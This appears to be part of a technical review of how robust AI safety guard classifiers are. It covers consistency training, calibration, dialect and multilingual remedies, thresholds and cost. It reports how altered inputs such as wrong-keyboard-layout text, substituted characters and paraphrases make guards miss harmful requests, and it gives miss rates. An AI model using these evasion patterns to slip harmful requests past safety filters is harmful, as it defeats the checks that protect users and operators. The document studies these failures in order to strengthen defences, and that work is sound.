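Training a guard on an alteration helps it handle that alteration. When the researchers removed the wrong-layout examples from an earlier version of the guard, its miss rate on wrong-layout text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. But the improvement can be very narrow. At one stage, the training program and the test program converted six Russian letters differently, and the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the wrong layout. After the researchers corrected this and rebalanced the altered examples, the released version missed 12.5%. The two versions differ in other ways, so the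 mismatch may not explain the whole drop.

The researchers then tried six more rounds of added data and one change of training objective. When either false alarms or misses on altered text fell, the other tended to rise. One round cut false alarms on a set of difficult benign prompts from 61% to 20%, and on text in the wrong layout from 26.2% to 22.2%, but misses on altered harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%. The researchers rejected that version because their rules did not allow such an increase. An operator whose traffic is almost entirely benign might reasonably have preferred it. All the experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might avoid the trade-off.

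### Training for consistent scores

Altered copies need labels, which they inherit from their originals. Pinneri and Louizos avoid labels altogether. They take several paraphrases of one answer, score each with the guard, calculate a single target score for the whole set and train the guard to give every paraphrase that score. If pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i, p̂ is the target and n is the number of paraphrases, the loss is the average distance from the target:

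L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The choice of target matters because this loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is actually safe. Pinneri and Louizos's main method works as follows, on their scale where 1 means safe:

1. Convert each score to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
2. Find the lower quartile Q₁, the median Q₂ and the upper quartile Q₃ of the log-odds.
3. Calculate the skewness, (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁). It is positive if the upper half of the middle scores is more spread out than the lower half.
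4. If the skewness is clearly positive, set the target low, for example at the 25th percentile. If it is clearly negative, set it high, for example at the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, use about the 40th.

Suppose five paraphrases of one answer get these scores:

| Paraphrase | Safety score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| D | 0.80 | 1.39 |
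| E | 0.95 | 2.94 |

The quartiles are −0.85, −0.41 and 1.39, so the skewness is about 0.60. The target is the 25th percentile, which is paraphrase B's score of 0.30. The loss is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.27. Training lowers the scores of D and E the most, and all five verdicts move towards unsafe.

The plain average of the five scores is 0.53. Training towards that target would teach the guard to label all five paraphrases safe, although it had labelled three of them unsafe, because two very high scores pull the average over the threshold. If this happens in many sets, the guard's scores drift upwards. In the extreme case, the guard would label everything safe, so its verdict would never change with the wording.

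Pinneri and Louizos observed this drift. In the three larger guards, averaging cut the flip rate in the middle band to 13.8%, compared with 28.7% for the skewness rule, and left at least some guards with no answers in the confidently unsafe band. Averaging also lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a test with human labels, by 0.7% relative to its starting level. The skewness rule raised accuracy by about 2.7%, so a developer who compared only flip rates would have chosen the method that lowered accuracy.

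The skewness rule can also make the guard miss real harm. If most paraphrases score as safe and a few score much lower, the rule sets a high target and trains the guard to ignore the low scores. That is right if the low scores were mistakes, but wrong if the harm was real and simply easier to detect in those wordings.

### What consistency training achieved

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average flip rate fell from 44.53% to 24.66%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.49% to 74.54%. The 24.66% figure may be too low, because the paper's rates for the three score bands average 27.8%.

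These averages give too much weight to the few low-scoring answers, so the next table groups the answers by the guard's verdict on the original wording. It shows the percentage of each group with at least one flip, before and after training.

| Guard | Original scored unsafe | Original scored safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
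| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |

After training, flips became less common among answers scored as unsafe, but more common among answers scored as safe in five of the six guards. For Llama Guard 3 8B, if training didn't change the share of answers scored as unsafe, flips would become less common overall only if that share was above about a tenth. It was probably much smaller, so more answers may have flipped after training than before. The guard's accuracy still improved. This may be because training lowered some wrongly high scores but left them close to the threshold, where flips are common.

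The averages hide problems with individual pairs. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B gave a sentence about the Mexican flag a score of 0.21 and its pirate-style paraphrase 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44, which are much closer but still on opposite sides of the threshold. Training on a paraphrase that changes the meaning can also make the guard misjudge a sentence it previously got right. The scores for "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", whose meanings arguably differ, went from 0.21 and 0.90 to 0.12 and 0.44. The guard now gives both the same verdict, but it flags an ordinary piece of security advice.

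Pinneri and Louizos also tested the retrained guards on the exaggerated styles described earlier, such as Shakespearean English, which they had left out of training. Most flip rates fell, but in the confidently safe band the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for its smaller version, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B.

### The link to calibration

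A guard is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are safe. Consistency training reduced the average calibration error of Llama Guard 3 8B from 0.26 to 0.18, and also reduced the error of the smaller Llama Guard and both ShieldGemma models. But the two Granite models, which started with much smaller errors, got worse, going from 0.05 to 0.09 and from 0.09 to 0.13.

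Temperature scaling calibrates a guard by dividing every log-odds value by the same positive number T. This never changes a sign, so with a threshold of 0.5 no verdict can change, as Pinneri and Louizos point out. They still suggest that calibration makes a guard steadier, because it lowered flip rates within bands. But scaling can lower those rates just by moving answers between bands. With T = 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69 and moves from the confidently safe band to the middle one. ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the middle band fell from 50% to 3% because thousands of stable answers could move into it.

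Temperature scaling doesn't make a classifier's verdicts steadier, but it is useful in a system that sends uncertain cases to a second model, because better-calibrated scores help identify those cases.

### Balanced training for dialects

Kim and colleagues looked for the cause of dialect errors by training their own filter, a small text encoder like NSFW-T. They kept the training set the same size and varied the share written in standard American English, with the rest coming from the five dialects in their test. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points.

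When the filter was trained only on standard English, its false-positive rate on a dialect differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. The gap fell to 5.2 points when dialect prompts made up 0.5% of the training set, and it almost disappeared when they made up 1% or more, which is about 40 of the roughly 4,150 prompts.

That is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy. The harmful and benign prompts came from different sources, and filters trained on a small amount of dialect text labelled more than 99.9% of the test prompts correctly. Harmful and benign messages from real users are harder to tell apart, and dialect from real speakers is more varied than dialect written by one language model.

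The researchers also compared two remedies for developers who have very little dialect text. Balanced sampling draws equal numbers of examples from each of twelve groups (harmful and benign prompts in six varieties of English) for every training step, repeating examples from the rare groups as needed. GroupDRO does the same but also gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors.

| Training method, 99.5% standard English | Average gap in false positives | Accuracy on the worst group |
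|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.24 points | 84.6% |
| Balanced sampling | 3.00 points | 90.8% |
| GroupDRO | 2.93 points | 91.5% |

Kim and colleagues credit balanced exposure for the improvement, because the extra weighting adds almost nothing. The comparison supports their point about weighting, but it is weaker evidence that balanced sampling helps. Results varied a great deal between runs, and the 2.2-point gain has a standard error of about 2.8 if the runs are independent, so ten runs can't rule out chance. Collecting a few dozen more dialect prompts had a clearer effect than either method.

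### From 13 training languages to 100

Collecting labelled examples in every language would be much harder. Bansal and Mishra trained CREST on 13 languages and rely on it to work in 100. They started from XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on text in 100 languages, and translated one set of prompts into all 100. They averaged the encoder's embeddings of these prompts for each language and clustered the averages into eight groups. They then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them and trained the encoder on the translations.

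To test whether a language benefits from training on its neighbours, the researchers trained one version on Hindi alone and another on Chinese alone. On the test that mixes safe and unsafe prompts, the Hindi version had an F1 of 81.3 in six languages from the Indian group, against 79.5 for the Chinese version. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version scored 83.1 and the Hindi version 82.1. Both differences are in the expected direction but small, so most of the transfer seems to come from XLM-R itself and not from the choice of groups.

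A classifier trained on one language can work nearly as well in another as one trained on that other language. Averaged over six tests in Assamese, a version trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and the one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi version did slightly better than one trained on Sindhi. But these averages again come from machine-translated tests, most of which contain no benign prompts.

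CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of questions about local cultural harms. Every item in the set counts as harmful, so the larger version's F1 of 56.8 means it caught only about 40% of them. Training on similar languages can teach a classifier to read a new language, but not which remarks are offensive in a particular place.

### A threshold for each language

If a language lowers a classifier's scores but doesn't change their ranking, a new threshold is enough. Aziz and colleagues often needed only a few labelled examples to find a better one. Examples from one language sometimes worked for others too. For Gemma, a classifier calibrated with one low-resource language had an average F1 of 0.91 both in that language and in the others. For Llama, the average F1 was 0.80 in the same language and 0.63 in the others.

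An operator can't reliably estimate a classifier's false-positive rate from a few examples. Aziz and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but real traffic is mostly harmless. Even if a threshold flags none of 300 benign examples, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1%. Setting a reliable threshold for a busy service therefore takes hundreds of benign examples in each language.

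Changing the threshold doesn't help when a classifier is poor at ranking harmful text above harmless text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's AUC was 0.985 on one Russian test but 0.888 on an English one, and the best possible threshold for each test set improved macro F1 by at most 0.003. A system that uses a different threshold for each language also has to identify the language first, which is difficult for short messages, mixed languages and dialects.

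### Larger guards, speed and money

An operator could use a large general-purpose model, since those in the tool-call tests were much steadier than most specialised guards. However, size alone doesn't guarantee steadiness. Oblakov and colleagues considered using a model with 32 billion parameters to relabel their training data, but on one sample it flagged 83% of the benign requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Their own model, which is about fifty times smaller, flagged 25%.

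Within a family, larger guards tend to make fewer errors but run more slowly. Oblakov and colleagues measured median times per verdict from about 7 to 360 milliseconds across 35 guards. YuFeng-XGuard took 17 milliseconds at 0.6 billion parameters and 72 at 8 billion, and Qwen3Guard took 37 and 153. In both families, the larger model took roughly four times as long, and its miss rate on altered Russian requests was lower, by 10 points for YuFeng-XGuard and 6 for Qwen3Guard. These times depend heavily on the setup. For example, HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14 milliseconds in this comparison and 33 in another configuration.

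Demirkiran and Ernstberger spent about $200 on models hosted by other companies for their main test. Four of the hosted setups produced about 46,500 verdicts, so the average cost was at most about 0.4 cents per verdict, or $4,300 per million tool calls. If a cheap classifier sent only 8% of the calls to such a model, as in one design built around a Gemini probe, the large model's cost would fall to about $340. The cheap classifier would still decide the other 92% alone, and any brittleness it has would affect those verdicts.

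| Remedy | Work before release | Extra work for each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based canonicalization | Rules for each language | Almost none |
| Translation | None if a good translator exists | A call to a translation model |
| Altered copies | About 5.5 hours on one GPU for HiveTraceGuard-Pro | None |
| Consistency training | Paraphrases, then four passes through them on one GPU | None |
| Separate thresholds | Labelled examples in each language | Identifying the language |
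| Larger guard | Little | Several times the delay, and a higher price |

An operator could combine the remedies in the table, for example by converting the input to a standard form with a few safe rules, running a small guard trained on altered text, and sending inputs with borderline scores to a larger model. Each addition needs its own test on benign and harmful text, since a rule that steadies one guard may remove a cue that another depends on.

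### When form carries meaning

A classifier that ignored form completely would pass every invariance test, but it would miss that capitals can express anger and that garbled text can be a warning sign. It could also confuse a slur with an innocent word that differs by one accent.

A system can keep this information by classifying both the original and the canonical version. If the verdicts agree, the system uses that verdict, and if they differ, a larger model or a person can review the original. Automatically taking the stricter verdict would be simpler, but it would give a benign request two chances of causing a false alarm.

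How much weight a classifier should give to a message's unusual form is partly a policy choice. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's built-in instructions list disguising a request with substituted characters or encoded text as a type of attack, but its training data contains thousands of altered requests labelled safe. When a message is typed in the wrong keyboard layout, the guard has to distinguish someone hiding a request from someone forgetting to switch keyboards.
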